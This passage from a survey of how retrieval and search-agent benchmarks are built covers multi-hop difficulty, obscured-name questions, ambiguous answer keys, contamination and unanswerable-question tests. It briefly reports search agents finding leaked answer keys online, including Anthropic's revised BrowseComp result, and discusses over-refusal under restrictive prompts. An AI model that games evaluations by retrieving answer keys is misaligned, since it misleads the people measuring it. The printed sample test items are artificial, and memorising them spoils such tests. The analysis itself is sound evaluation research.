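| Multi-hop | 13% | 37% |
| Multi-hop through entities with many links | 17% | 25% |
| Counterfactual | 64% | 38% |
| Open-ended | 40% | 79% |

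The low closed-book score on multi-hop questions suggests that recent papers limit memorization. They don't eliminate it, partly because new papers repeat established facts.

Counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if a method or condition were different, are poor tests of retrieval because their answer keys require cautious reasoning, which a model can often provide without documents. Qwen2.5-72B's closed-book score on these questions rose to 87% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Retrieved documents lowered the score, perhaps because the model declined to answer when the documents didn't discuss the hypothetical case.

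Lin and colleagues also compared retrieval methods. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the generator, standard RAG scored between 42% and 49% on the three subjects, and EvoReasoner, which searches both text and a graph, scored between 69% and 76%. But EvoReasoner could search the graph that the questions came from. A system that had to build its own graph would probably miss some of the paths that the questions were based on.

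### Do more hops make a question harder?

Khodadad and colleagues tested 14 models on chemistry questions with one to four hops. The expected figures below assume independent steps, so they raise the average single-hop accuracy to the power of the number of hops:

| Hops | Accuracy with gold evidence | Expected | Closed-book accuracy | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 39% | 39% |
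| 2 | 64% | 54% | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 64% | 40% | 33% | 6% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 2% |

Accuracy falls with the second hop but barely changes after that. This pattern is especially hard to explain in the closed-book scores if models have to recall four equally difficult facts. Some of the steps are probably common knowledge, such as that photosynthesis produces oxygen, and some descriptions probably give away the answer. Khodadad and colleagues also dropped every question that all the models got wrong. If long questions were more likely to be dropped, the decline would look smaller than it was.

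In GRADE, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 68% on two-hop questions to 48% on five-hop questions in sports, and from 58% to 49% in health. These drops are much smaller than they would be if each hop had the same, independent chance of success, in which case five-hop accuracy would be about 38% in sports and 26% in health.

Difficulty can also change when the number of hops stays the same. In HybridRAG-Bench, adding a condition to a single-hop question raised the score of standard RAG from 52% to 68%, probably because the extra words helped the retriever. Standard RAG scored 12 points lower on multi-hop questions whose paths ran through entities with many links than on other multi-hop questions. Such entities appear in many documents, so a search returns more related but useless text. Yet the same questions were slightly easier to answer from memory, perhaps because entities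 with many links tend to be well known. A question's difficulty therefore depends on the system as well as the path, and a difficulty score that works for one retriever or generator may rank questions wrongly for another.

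## Hiding names so that each step needs a search

A long path makes a question hard only if the system has to follow it. The names in GRADE's question about Matthew Perry let a search skip a step. Tests for search agents, which query the web many times before they answer, try to prevent this by hiding names. The question writer starts from an answer, follows links to other facts, and replaces names, dates and places with descriptions until no single search finds the answer.

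### Writing backward from the answer

The best-known test of this kind is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 human-written questions that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *LakeQA* (2026), each writer began with a fact and added conditions until no other answer met all of them. The writer then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models of the time could not find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

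A question built this way is hard to answer because the searcher may have to look through thousands of candidates, but checking an answer only requires confirming that it meets each condition. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a newer test in the same style, reports that people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

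### One question in three rounds

| Round | Question | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When did *The Dark Knight Rises* come out? | Search for the title |
| 1. Hide the film | When did the film with Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine come out? | Search for the three names together |
| 2. Hide the actors | Which year's film brought together Ivan Locke from *Locke*, Churchill from *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker from the 1969 *Italian Job*? | Look up each actor and compare their films |
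| 3. Blur the clues | Which year's film brought together the only person on screen in a drama set in a car, an Oscar winner for playing a British prime minister, and the leader of the gold thieves in a 1960s comedy? | Identify the older films, then the actors, then compare |

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, use a version of the round 2 question to explain their method. They choose the actors so that a system needs every clue. Let C_i be the set of films with actor i, and f(C) the set of release years of the films in C. They require that

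|f(C_i ∩ C_j)| ≥ 2 for every pair of actors, and

C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ C_3 = {*The Dark Knight Rises*}.

Hardy and Oldman were also in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), Hardy and Caine in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine in *Batman Begins* (2005). A system that ignores one clue therefore has at least two years to choose from. This rules out the redundant clues that Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA.

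In round 3, a single clue can fit several people. Meryl Streep also won an Oscar for playing a British prime minister, but she hasn't made a film with both Hardy and Caine, so the answer is still 2012. If the question writer makes the clue vaguer, such as "an actor who has played a British prime minister", *Dunkirk* (2017) also fits. Its cast includes Hardy, Caine in an uncredited voice role, and Kenneth Branagh, who later played Boris Johnson on television. The question then has two correct answers, and a checker could easily miss 2017.

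A current model probably knows all these actors and could answer without searching. Automatic methods therefore tend to start from obscure people and things.

### Automatic versions

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-9K*, generated 3,000 questions at each of three levels, starting from names in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They then had Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent with 30 billion parameters, answer them:

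| Level | Facts behind the question | What the question hides | Average tool calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three facts about one thing | The main name, behind a synonym or close description | 4.30 | 72% |
| 2 | A chain of three things | Names, dates and places for one or two of them | 10.74 | 71% |
| 3 | A chain of about six things | All names, dates and places | 20.23 | 24% |

A tool call is usually a search or a visit to a page. At level 3, the question writer must replace names with roles, dates with historical eras, and places with descriptions of their geography or culture. Each link in the chain must require a new search, and no page may contain more than two consecutive items from the chain.

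In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax describes using a model to rewrite a starting question repeatedly, obscuring more of the names each time, until the question separates strong agents from weak ones. Early versions are easy and need only basic searching, while later ones need evidence from several sources.

Huawei Cloud's *SearchArt* (2026) builds a graph from web pages and picks the parts it rates most difficult. A language model writes a question from each part, hiding names, relations, dates, places and numbers, then lengthens the chain with more facts from the same part.

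One component of SearchArt's difficulty rating is meant to measure how widely the evidence is scattered. It divides the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean, which measures how unevenly the facts are divided among the sources. Three sources with two facts each score 0, while three sources with four, one and one score 0.71, although their evidence is more concentrated. Six facts from a single source also score 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish the most concentrated evidence from an even spread.

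Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, also follow a path of linked facts and hide the names along it. They control difficulty through the length of the path and the number of hidden names. They keep the facts as a list of claims, which lets them check how much of the intended evidence an agent has found.

One of their examples starts with a European tour that ended in the year a film about a US president came out. The tour visited a continent, and a writer linked to that continent published research on African literature with "polyphony" in the title. The question asks which journal published it, and the answer is *Research in African Literatures*. The seven claims behind the question include the tour's name and the release of *Lincoln* in 2012, but neither helps to find the journal. A search for the research topic and "polyphony" might be enough, and the question almost contains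 the journal's name.

### What the number of searches measures

The number of tool calls is a common measure of difficulty. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated 66,000 questions, partly by removing clues that were too specific. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 11.2 tool calls per question on a sample of 5,000. The averages for six earlier datasets ranged from 5.4 to 10.6, but Zhou and colleagues took most of those from other work, so the agents may have differed.

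More tool calls don't necessarily mean more failures. In DeepResearch-9K, the average number of calls more than doubled between levels 1 and 2, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. An agent may also keep searching after it has found the answer. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful attempts at questions from the OpenSeeker dataset averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, although the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. In 20% of these attempts, the model named the answer before any retrieved text contained it.

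Deng and colleagues give a lower bound on the searches a question requires. Let P be any set of clues that is enough to identify the answer. Let E(P) be the fewest searches that can return evidence for all of P, and d(P) the length of the longest chain in which each search needs a name or value from the one before. A system that relies only on retrieved evidence needs at least

min over P of max( E(P), d(P) )

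searches. The minimum is over every sufficient set of clues, including any that the question writer overlooked.

In round 2 of the film question, all three clues are necessary. One page about each actor can give both the older role and the actor's other films, so E is 3. The question already contains the words for all three searches, so d is 1. The bound is therefore three searches, which can run in parallel. If the question also mentioned a masked villain called Bane, a single search could find the film, no matter how many other clues the question had.

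Deng and colleagues use this to identify three kinds of shortcut: a clue that is too specific, a page that supports several clues, and a name or number that a system can search for directly. In their method, FORT, they choose facts that each reveal little and take them from different sources. They also blur exact values, so 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". They prefer subjects without an English Wikipedia page to limit another shortcut, answering from memory.

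Luo and colleagues' lists of claims can also show how much of the intended path an agent follows. On 320 training questions, with eight attempts at each, agents found a median of only 42% of the supposedly necessary claims in correct attempts and 26% in incorrect ones. Agents may have recalled some of the missing facts from memory, and the automatic judge may have overlooked others. But the example about the tour suggests that many were never necessary.

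### When a description fits more than one thing

Hiding a name often makes a question ambiguous. To illustrate level 2, Wu and colleagues replace a name with "the mathematician who won the first Fields Medal", but two mathematicians, Lars Ahlfors and Jesse Douglas, received the first medals in 1936.

A description can also be false. Wu and colleagues' sample level 3 question asks for a library that holds parts of an ancient biblical manuscript, in a city "once divided during the Cold War". The expected answer is Leipzig University Library, but Leipzig was in East Germany and was never divided. The agent accepted Leipzig anyway, reasoning that it fit the "divided" context. A more careful agent might have rejected it and searched for a library in Berlin.

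Questions written by people have similar faults. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents, describes a question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. *FineVerify* (2026) used a model to check each condition of the BrowseComp-Plus questions separately and found 10 errors. In one question, several sports teams met every condition.

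Chen and colleagues check for such faults with two independent agents. One tries the question repeatedly to measure how often it succeeds. The other attempts the question and looks for rival answers before it sees the answer key. The method also tests each pair of clues on its own to find shortcuts. If a question fails, the writer can strengthen or weaken a clue a limited number of times before discarding the question. Even then, the agents can rule out only the rival answers they find.

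SearchArt's checks are better at finding unsolvable questions than ambiguous ones. SearchArt first drops or downgrades questions that a model can answer without searching. The same model then tries the rest with search tools, and a stronger agent tries those the model solved at most half the time. SearchArt keeps a question if the stronger agent gives the expected answer at least once.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers and each attempt finds one of them at random. The first agent will match the answer key about half the time, which makes the question look difficult. With four attempts, the stronger agent has a 94% chance of matching the key at least once, so the ambiguous question would probably pass. SearchArt also requires the supporting evidence to determine a single answer, but evidence taken from one part of a graph may not include the other answer.

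*CMASS* (2026), a test for search agents, has a stricter rule. For each plausible rival answer, the checker must find a fact that shows which condition it fails. Failing to find evidence for the rival isn't enough to exclude it. In the blurred film question, *Dunkirk* meets every condition, so the checker would find no such fact and couldn't exclude it.

Showing that the evidence supports the answer is a separate problem. MiniMax lists the evidence each question requires and accepts an agent's attempt for training only if the answer rests on text the agent retrieved. Luo and colleagues require each claim to be specific and verifiable from public web pages. The claims about the tour and *Lincoln* could pass both tests, so a question may not need a claim even if the claim is true and well supported.

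### Current scores and what models remember

BrowseComp has become much easier for AI systems. In October 2026, a leaderboard from Steel.dev listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, although another table it cites gives the same model 90.4%. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, ran the test itself in August, and its best result was 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%), for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model searches better than another.

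Part of these scores probably comes from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s closed-book tests, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports a test in which six models searched a collection with all supporting evidence removed. Their average fell to 6%, from 26% with no search. Misleading pages may have drawn the models away from correct answers, or the models may have declined to give answers they couldn't confirm, which could be what a user wants.

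*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that people wrote about obscure events from the previous 90 days. Reviewers used several models to suggest rival answers and checked these by hand. People solved 31% of the questions and found them about as hard as BrowseComp's, but eleven models scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 72% to 43%. Without searching, every model scored below 2%.

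### Answers that leak through live search

An agent with web access can also find the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of leak: search results that point to a copy of the test, pages with the question or its source, and pages with both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, Tongyi DeepResearch found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found a leaked answer, it answered correctly over 95% of the time.

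The effect on the total score can be much smaller, because the agent might have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Anthropic revised its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector flagged 11 more questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 right, so the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. This correction covers only the leaks that the detector found.

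Wang and colleagues recommend blocking access to copies of the test, publishing the agents' searches for others to inspect, and keeping test questions private or generating new ones. A company testing search over its own files can avoid the problem more easily, as long as the agent can't reach the answer key.

### Training and testing with the same recipe

Developers use most of these automatic methods to make training questions. If the test questions come from the same method, a higher score may partly reflect the agent's familiarity with that method's patterns. Wu and colleagues divided DeepResearch-9K into 7,226 training examples and 1,774 test questions, all from the same three levels. An agent trained on examples like the Leipzig question could learn to accept descriptions that are only roughly true. This would help on test questions with the same fault but could make the agent less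 reliable elsewhere.

Using a separate test doesn't fully solve this. Wu and colleagues also tested their agents on BrowseComp-Plus, but they had used a language model to turn features of that set's questions into rules for writing new ones. Deng and colleagues removed the roughly 0.01% of generated examples that shared runs of words with other material, but this kind of filter can't catch questions that only share a style.

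FORT's training questions raised BrowseComp scores by 18 to 21 points for models of three sizes, but raised scores on WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, by only 5 to 12 points. This difference is weak evidence that the models overfit to BrowseComp's style, because the BrowseComp tests, unlike the WideSearch tests, also used a method for managing long search histories. Without that method, the BrowseComp gains ranged from 5 to 19 points.

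SearchArt tries to avoid overfitting by adding more natural questions. One asks whether a single 32-inch monitor would suit someone better than two 27-inch ones for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games. Answering it requires current prices, product comparisons and some judgment about the user's needs, but the question has no hidden names.

### Short answers and broader research

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUEST* that questions with a single answer don't prepare agents for much of the work people want from them. Writing a report may require combining sources, resolving disagreements and explaining conclusions, while answering a BrowseComp question only requires finding a fact. A single right-or-wrong score also gives no credit for partial progress.

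A tree of requirements replaces the single answer. For factual tasks, a program checks the requirements at the ends of the branches and combines the results into a score. For open-ended reports, an LLM judge rates the agent's report and a reference report on the same requirements. The score is A / (A + R), where A is the agent's rating and R is the reference's, so equal ratings give 0.5.

Graders can score short answers more reliably than reports. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's answers as hard to find but easy to verify. Two graders will usually agree on whether an agent named the right library, but they may disagree on whether a report shows insight. In QUEST, a language model also writes the reference report and sets the requirements' weights, so its preferences affect the score.

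But a reliable grader can still apply a wrong answer key. For the blurred film question, it would mark 2017 wrong every time, even though *Dunkirk* meets all the conditions.

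## Questions the collection cannot answer

Sometimes a collection has no complete answer to a question, and a good system should recognize this instead of guessing. The best response depends on what is wrong, as four cases involving Tom Hanks illustrate:

| Problem | Question | What the collection has | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland? | Nothing about Hanks or the film | Say that the collection has no answer |
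| Partly missing evidence | The same question | A page on Hanks that links the role to *Cast Away*, but nothing that names the director | Name the film and say that the director is missing |
| False premise | When did Tom Hanks win an Oscar for *Cast Away*? | A page showing that he was nominated but another actor won | Correct the mistake |
| Underspecified request | Who directed the Tom Hanks film? | Pages on dozens of his films | Ask which film |

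Missing evidence is probably harder to notice when the collection contains part of what the question requires. The retriever returns a clearly relevant page, and the answer lacks only one name, which the generator can supply from memory or invent.

### Six categories and three measures

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduce UAEval4RAG, a method that writes unanswerable requests for any collection. It covers six categories. The table gives an example of each, along with the share of acceptable responses from two 2024 models on 600 requests generated from MuSiQue's source text:

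| Category | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-database | How do I create a social media account with Wheel of Names? | 85% | 97% |
| False presupposition | When did the first Disney resort in Georgia open? | 77% | 93% |
| Nonsensical | How long would it take all 22 million residents of Beijing to walk to Shanghai? | 58% | 83% |
| Safety-concerned | How can I disable the seat belt warning in other people's cars? | 52% | 94% |
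| Underspecified | Who was the Prime Minister in 1956? | 45% | 70% |
| Modality-limited | Monitor social media for live news of Disney's building projects | 42% | 90% |

Out-of-database requests are relevant to the collection but have no answer in it. Modality-limited requests need a kind of input or output that the system doesn't support, such as live monitoring or photos.

For every category except out-of-database, a language model receives a random chunk, a definition of the category and some examples. It writes a request and explains why the request fits the category, and a second prompt is used to check the request and the explanation. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 requests from each of two collections and on average judged 92% to fit their category.

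Some of the published examples are doubtful. According to its explanation, the Beijing question assumes that 22 million people could walk over 1,000 kilometers in a single day, but the question doesn't mention a day. A system could reasonably answer that the walk would take about a month at 40 kilometers a day, and it would probably fail the test.

An LLM judge labels each response as an answer, a request for clarification or a refusal. The unanswered ratio is the share of refusals, and the ask-for-clarification ratio is the share of requests for clarification. For the acceptable ratio, the judge applies different criteria to each category of request. If a request has a false premise, the system can refuse or correct the mistake, and may then answer the corrected question. If a request is modality-limited, the system has to state that it doesn't support the format, so "I don't know" isn't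 enough.

Peng and colleagues also labeled 150 responses themselves. Three LLM judges agreed with them on which responses were acceptable in 81% to 84% of cases. Some of the disagreements may come from inconsistent instructions. Under the written criteria, refusing an underspecified request is acceptable, but an example in the judge's prompt marks "I don't know" as unacceptable for the Prime Minister question because the system should have asked which country.

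Both models had difficulty with underspecified requests. Retrieval may make these requests harder. For example, if the top result is about Anthony Eden, Britain's Prime Minister in 1956, the generator may not detect that the question doesn't name a country. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test based on conversations, reports that newer models still struggle with such requests. In a conversation, earlier turns can supply the missing detail. "Is a pet allowed?" is underspecified by itself, but not right after a question about a particular campsite.

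### False premises

The Comprehensive RAG Benchmark (CRAG) is a set of 4,409 questions that Meta used for a competition in 2024. *Honest AI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its false-premise questions, which asks for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album from before she moved to pop. She has never released a rap album, so the expected answer is "invalid question".

A system needs more evidence to reject a question's premise than to say it can't confirm it. A complete discography shows whether someone released a rap album, but a short biography that doesn't mention one is not enough to rule it out. If the collection has only the biography, the most accurate response is that the collection mentions no such album, but a grader looking for "invalid question" might not give this full credit.

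CRAG gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. To avoid wrong answers, the *Honest AI* team trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to decline most questions. They replaced the answers in the training data with "I don't know", except for comparison questions, false-premise questions and those with answers such as "yes" or "true". The model came first on false-premise questions in one of the competition's tasks, with a score of 64.6%.

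This training taught the model to give only a few answers, one of which was "invalid question", so it may have rejected valid questions too. Testing it only on questions with false premises can't show whether it did. A tester could check by pairing the rap album question with one about Swift's country albums, where the premise is true. Across all types of questions, the model scored only 0.096 in one of the competition's online evaluations, where a system that always says "I don't know" would score 0.

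### Making evidence unavailable

A test writer can make a question unanswerable by asking about something the collection doesn't cover. MultiHop-RAG's 301 unanswerable questions, which Tang and Yang call null queries, work this way. GPT-4 wrote them about entities outside the set that links the news claims, and Tang and Yang added fictional news sources to make them seem realistic. The system is expected to respond that there isn't enough information. But if an invented name appears in no document, a system can notice its absence without judging what the retrieved text supports.

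UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions are about real subjects. The program extracts key phrases from the collection, downloads recent news about them, and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then retrieves the six most similar chunks from the collection, and a model tries to answer the question from them. If the model's answer doesn't match the one from the news article, the program labels the question unanswerable.

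A question can pass this check even when the collection can answer it. If one of the six chunks contains the answer but the model misreads it, the answers won't match and the question will pass. The same can happen if the collection supports a different but equally good answer.

TRIAD instead takes questions that the collection can answer and withholds the evidence. Brehme and Jatowt replaced the retriever's results with five chunks that a language model had labeled irrelevant. Only these chunks have to be free of the answer, so there is no need to search the whole collection. However, this tests only the generator, not whether the retriever would have found the evidence or returned something more misleading.

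Liu and colleagues generate CRUMQs, their unanswerable multi-hop questions, in five steps:

1. A language model extracts topics from the requests that come with the collection and from the gold documents for those requests. A program removes topics that are nearly identical.
2. For each topic, the program downloads up to 200 related recent articles from Google News, the medical database PubMed and several preprint servers.
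3. The program divides the articles and gold documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens, and a model removes irrelevant ones. The program then forms groups of two to six chunks, each with at least one chunk from outside the collection. From each group, a language model writes up to ten multi-hop questions with answers.
4. A search returns the ten chunks in the collection that best match each question, and a model checks that they don't answer it.
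5. A model explains how to answer the question from all the evidence, including the outside articles, and counts the hops. A model also rates whether the evidence is necessary and sufficient, and whether the answer is correct and unique. Liu and colleagues discard questions with the wrong number of hops or a rating below 1 out of 2 on any criterion.

A question is fully unanswerable if every chunk in its group comes from outside the collection, and partly unanswerable if the group also includes a chunk from the collection. Suppose an article in the collection names the company building a bridge, and a newer outside article gives the date that company went bankrupt. A system asked when the builder of the bridge went bankrupt can find the company but not the date.

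A tester can control how much evidence is missing by changing the mix of chunks. The last step may admit some weak questions because its threshold, a rating of 1, is only halfway up the scale.

Brehme and Jatowt object that this method can't be used for private subjects, such as a firm's contracts, because public websites won't have the missing facts. The firm could hold back some of its own documents and use them as the outside articles, but it would have to make sure that no other file repeats their facts.

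### Why models pass one test and fail the other

On TRIAD's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B detected that the evidence was missing in over 99% of cases. GPT-5 nano did so for 94% of the questions from MuSiQue's text and 95% of those from HotpotQA's. Each source supplied about 480 questions, so the first two models failed on two or three per source and GPT-5 nano on 25 to 30.

The results for CRUMQs were far worse. Liu and colleagues tested three larger models in RAG systems that used the same embeddings and retrieval method. They also generated out-of-database questions for the same collections with UAEval4RAG:

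| Model | Acceptable responses, UAEval4RAG | Acceptable responses, CRUMQs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 24% |

Liu and colleagues write that these models gave far fewer acceptable responses to CRUMQs, but GPT-5's ratios for the two sets both round to 28%. Their table still marks the difference as statistically significant. The table probably contains an error, because ratios this close can't differ significantly with 3,048 questions in each set.

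The rows for GPT-5 and GPT-4o may have been switched in one half of the table. As published, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 7% of the UAEval4RAG questions and 35% of CRUMQs, while GPT-4o did so on 43% and 1%. Switching them back would make each model's behavior more consistent. One model's acceptable ratio would then fall from 67% to 28% and the other's from 28% to 24%, which fits what Liu and colleagues write. This is only a guess, but it makes GPT-5's apparently unchanged acceptable ratio weak evidence that the model handles both sets equally well.

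The mistake wouldn't affect the main contrast with TRIAD, since all three models gave acceptable responses to only about a quarter of CRUMQs. The gap could have several causes.

One difference is the evidence that the models received. TRIAD's generator received five chunks that didn't help, while the systems answering CRUMQs ran their own searches and could find part of an answer. In the bridge example, a system might find the company and an older article about its debts, then give an unsupported date. Liu and colleagues also found that acceptable responses became less common with more hops. Questions with more hops may give a system more partial evidence from which to construct an answer.

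The two tests also measure different things. Brehme and Jatowt checked whether the model said that the supplied text was insufficient. Liu and colleagues used UAEval4RAG's acceptable ratio, which for out-of-database questions requires a refusal or a statement that the collection lacks the information. When the evidence is partial, an LLM judge has to apply these criteria to more complicated responses. For example, if a system names the company and says that it went bankrupt "reportedly in 2025", the judge has to decide whether "reportedly" is enough of a warning.

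Both tests count an answer from memory as a failure, even if it is correct. That may suit a law firm that wants answers only from its own files, but someone using a general assistant may be glad to get a correct answer from any source. Most of the failures on CRUMQs remain even when such answers are excluded. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unacceptable response to 77% of the questions and the expected answer to 19%, so at least 58% of its responses were neither acceptable nor the expected answer. The corresponding minimum is 54% for GPT-5 and 64% for GPT-4o.

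Differences in prompts could also explain part of the gap. When Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o more restrictive instructions, its acceptable ratio on requests generated from MuSiQue's text rose from 62% to 86%. The collection matters too, since GPT-4o's 85% on out-of-database questions from MuSiQue's text is higher than the 67% that Liu and colleagues report for the same method on other collections.

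TRIAD allows for an unanswerable version with one partly relevant chunk, but the reported test used only irrelevant chunks. The high detection rates therefore show that models can recognize a complete failure of retrieval, which is probably the easiest case. A tester could measure the effect of partial evidence by giving one model the same questions and prompt with none, some or all of the gold evidence.

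### Proving that an answer is missing

Some CRUMQs may be answerable after all. A question is answerable if any set of documents in the collection supports an answer, so a tester has to rule out every set to show that it is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues check only the ten chunks that a search returns, and UAEval4RAG checks only six.

These checks are weakest for bridge questions, because the search uses the question as written. If the collection did have a report of the bridge builder's bankruptcy, that report might not mention the bridge and could fall outside the top ten. The check would then accept the question as unanswerable.

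Suppose that a share a of the candidate questions have an answer in the collection, and that the search returns all the evidence for a share r of those. If the model checking the chunks makes no mistakes, the share of accepted questions that are really answerable is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)].

The keyword retriever that Shen and colleagues tested found both gold documents in its first five results for 23% to 61.5% of questions. If r is in this range and 20% of the candidates are answerable, 9% to 16% of the accepted questions would have the wrong label. The 20% is only an assumption, and a search that returns ten chunks should do somewhat better.

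These errors penalize good systems. An agentic system that finds the company and then searches for its bankruptcy might discover the overlooked report and answer correctly, but the test would count this as a failure, while a system that searches once and finds nothing would get credit for declining to answer.

A more thorough check would search for the intermediate answers, which the question writer already has. Searching for the company by name would be much more likely to find a report of its bankruptcy. The tester could also use several retrievers, or have a search agent try to answer each question before accepting it.

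Dates can also help. If the newest document in the collection is from 2023, the collection can't report a bankruptcy in 2025. But the fact itself has to be newer than the collection, because an article from 2025 may repeat something that happened in 2019, which the collection could easily contain.

### Why a test also needs answerable questions

A system that declines every request would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, as long as the wording of its refusal satisfied the criteria. Peng and colleagues therefore combine the acceptable ratio with the share of answerable questions that the system gets right:

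joint score = 0.7 × correct answers + 0.3 × acceptable responses

A system that always declines gets no correct answers, so its joint score is at most 30. That maximum is slightly higher than the 29.2 that Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, scored on MuSiQue. Gemini Pro gave acceptable responses to 61% of the unanswerable requests but answered only 15.6% of the answerable questions correctly.

Peng and colleagues' experiment with prompts shows what declining more often can cost. These are GPT-4o's results on MuSiQue, with joint scores calculated from the formula:

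| Prompt | Answerable questions attempted | Answered correctly | Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% | 52.8 |
| More restrictive | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% | 56.5 |
| Most restrictive | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% | 37.6 |

The second prompt lowered the score on answerable questions by 5 points, and the third lowered it by 33. Peng and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is fair only for the second prompt. The system was also worse at choosing which questions to answer with the third prompt than with the second. About 75% of the answers it attempted with the second prompt were correct, compared with 64% with the third and 62% with the default.

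The best prompt depends on how many unanswerable requests the system receives. If every failure is equally bad, the weights in the joint score can represent the shares of answerable and unanswerable requests. The second prompt then beats the default only when more than about 17% of requests are unanswerable. A company whose users rarely ask about information the collection lacks might do better with the default.

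But a wrong answer is often worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it is worthwhile only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

Apart from its half points, CRAG gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong answer (c = 1) and gives 0 for declining, so a system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, as it might in medicine, the threshold rises to 80%. In the *Honest AI* tests, Llama 3 8B with retrieved documents got 34 of 100 finance questions right and 66 wrong. It scored −0.32, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

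Newer tests also include both answerable and unanswerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures whether a generator declines when evidence is missing, as well as how well it combines evidence, reasons, applies logic and reads tables. A system that always declined would do well in only one of these five categories. But if the two kinds of questions differ in subject or wording, a model may learn to tell them apart without checking the evidence. MuSiQue's paired versions prevent this by using the same wording for both.

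TRIAD could easily pair each unanswerable item with the answerable question it started as. GPT-5 nano most often failed to recognize that evidence was missing, but it also had the highest average score for correct answers when the RAG system searched normally. It may simply decline less often than the other models. To check this, a tester would need to count how often each model declines the same questions when it has all the gold evidence.

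## Searching for questions that a system gets wrong

Most of the methods described so far decide what makes a question hard before any system has tried it. A tester can also run a system first and let its failures decide which questions to keep. In full, this is a loop with four steps:

1. A question writer produces a question, an answer key and the gold evidence.
2. The system answers the question.
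3. A grader compares the answer with the key.
4. If the answer is wrong, the tester keeps the question. If it is right, the question writer alters the question and the system tries again, up to a set number of times.

For example, if a system can say who directed *Cast Away*, the question writer might identify the film by the name of Tom Hanks's character instead of by its title. If the system still answers correctly, the writer might replace that name with a description.

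People did this by hand at first, as in *Beat the AI* and BrowseComp. MiniMax has since automated the rewriting. Many automatic tools still skip the fourth step.

### Aiming at likely weaknesses

*RAG-TESTER* never alters a question after seeing the result. Its developers instead tried to write questions that were likely to cause failures. They took 30 PDF files from the internet, had GPT-5 Nano write another 30, and generated 50 questions for each file. The questions are of three types:

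| Type | How the tool chooses the subject | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult passage | Picks passages with low readability scores, which usually have long words and sentences | What are the key financial figures for New Mexico's conservation efforts? |
| Document coverage | Picks parts of the document that no other question has used | What metrics are common for evaluating continuous prediction models? |
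| Negative rejection | Picks something the document doesn't cover | What are the three main functions of the human respiratory system? |

For comparison, the developers generated the same number of questions without these strategies. The 24 systems failed 6.6% more often on RAG-TESTER's questions than on the simpler ones. OpenAI's models failed 24.5% more often on RAG-TESTER's questions, but the open-weight models failed slightly more often on the simpler ones. The choice of documents had a far larger effect, with questions about the internet files causing 64% more failures than questions about the generated ones.

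The developers don't report failures by question type, so it isn't clear which strategy helped. Each system also searched only the file a question was assigned to, so the test doesn't measure whether a retriever would pick the right document from a large collection.

Giskard, a company that makes testing software, offers a toolkit called RAGET that also fixes its question types in advance. Giskard's *Generate business tests with RAGET* lists seven types and the parts of a RAG system that each is meant to test:

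| Type | Example | Parts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | What is the capital of France? | Generator, retriever, router |
| Complex | What is the capital of the country of Victor Hugo? | Generator |
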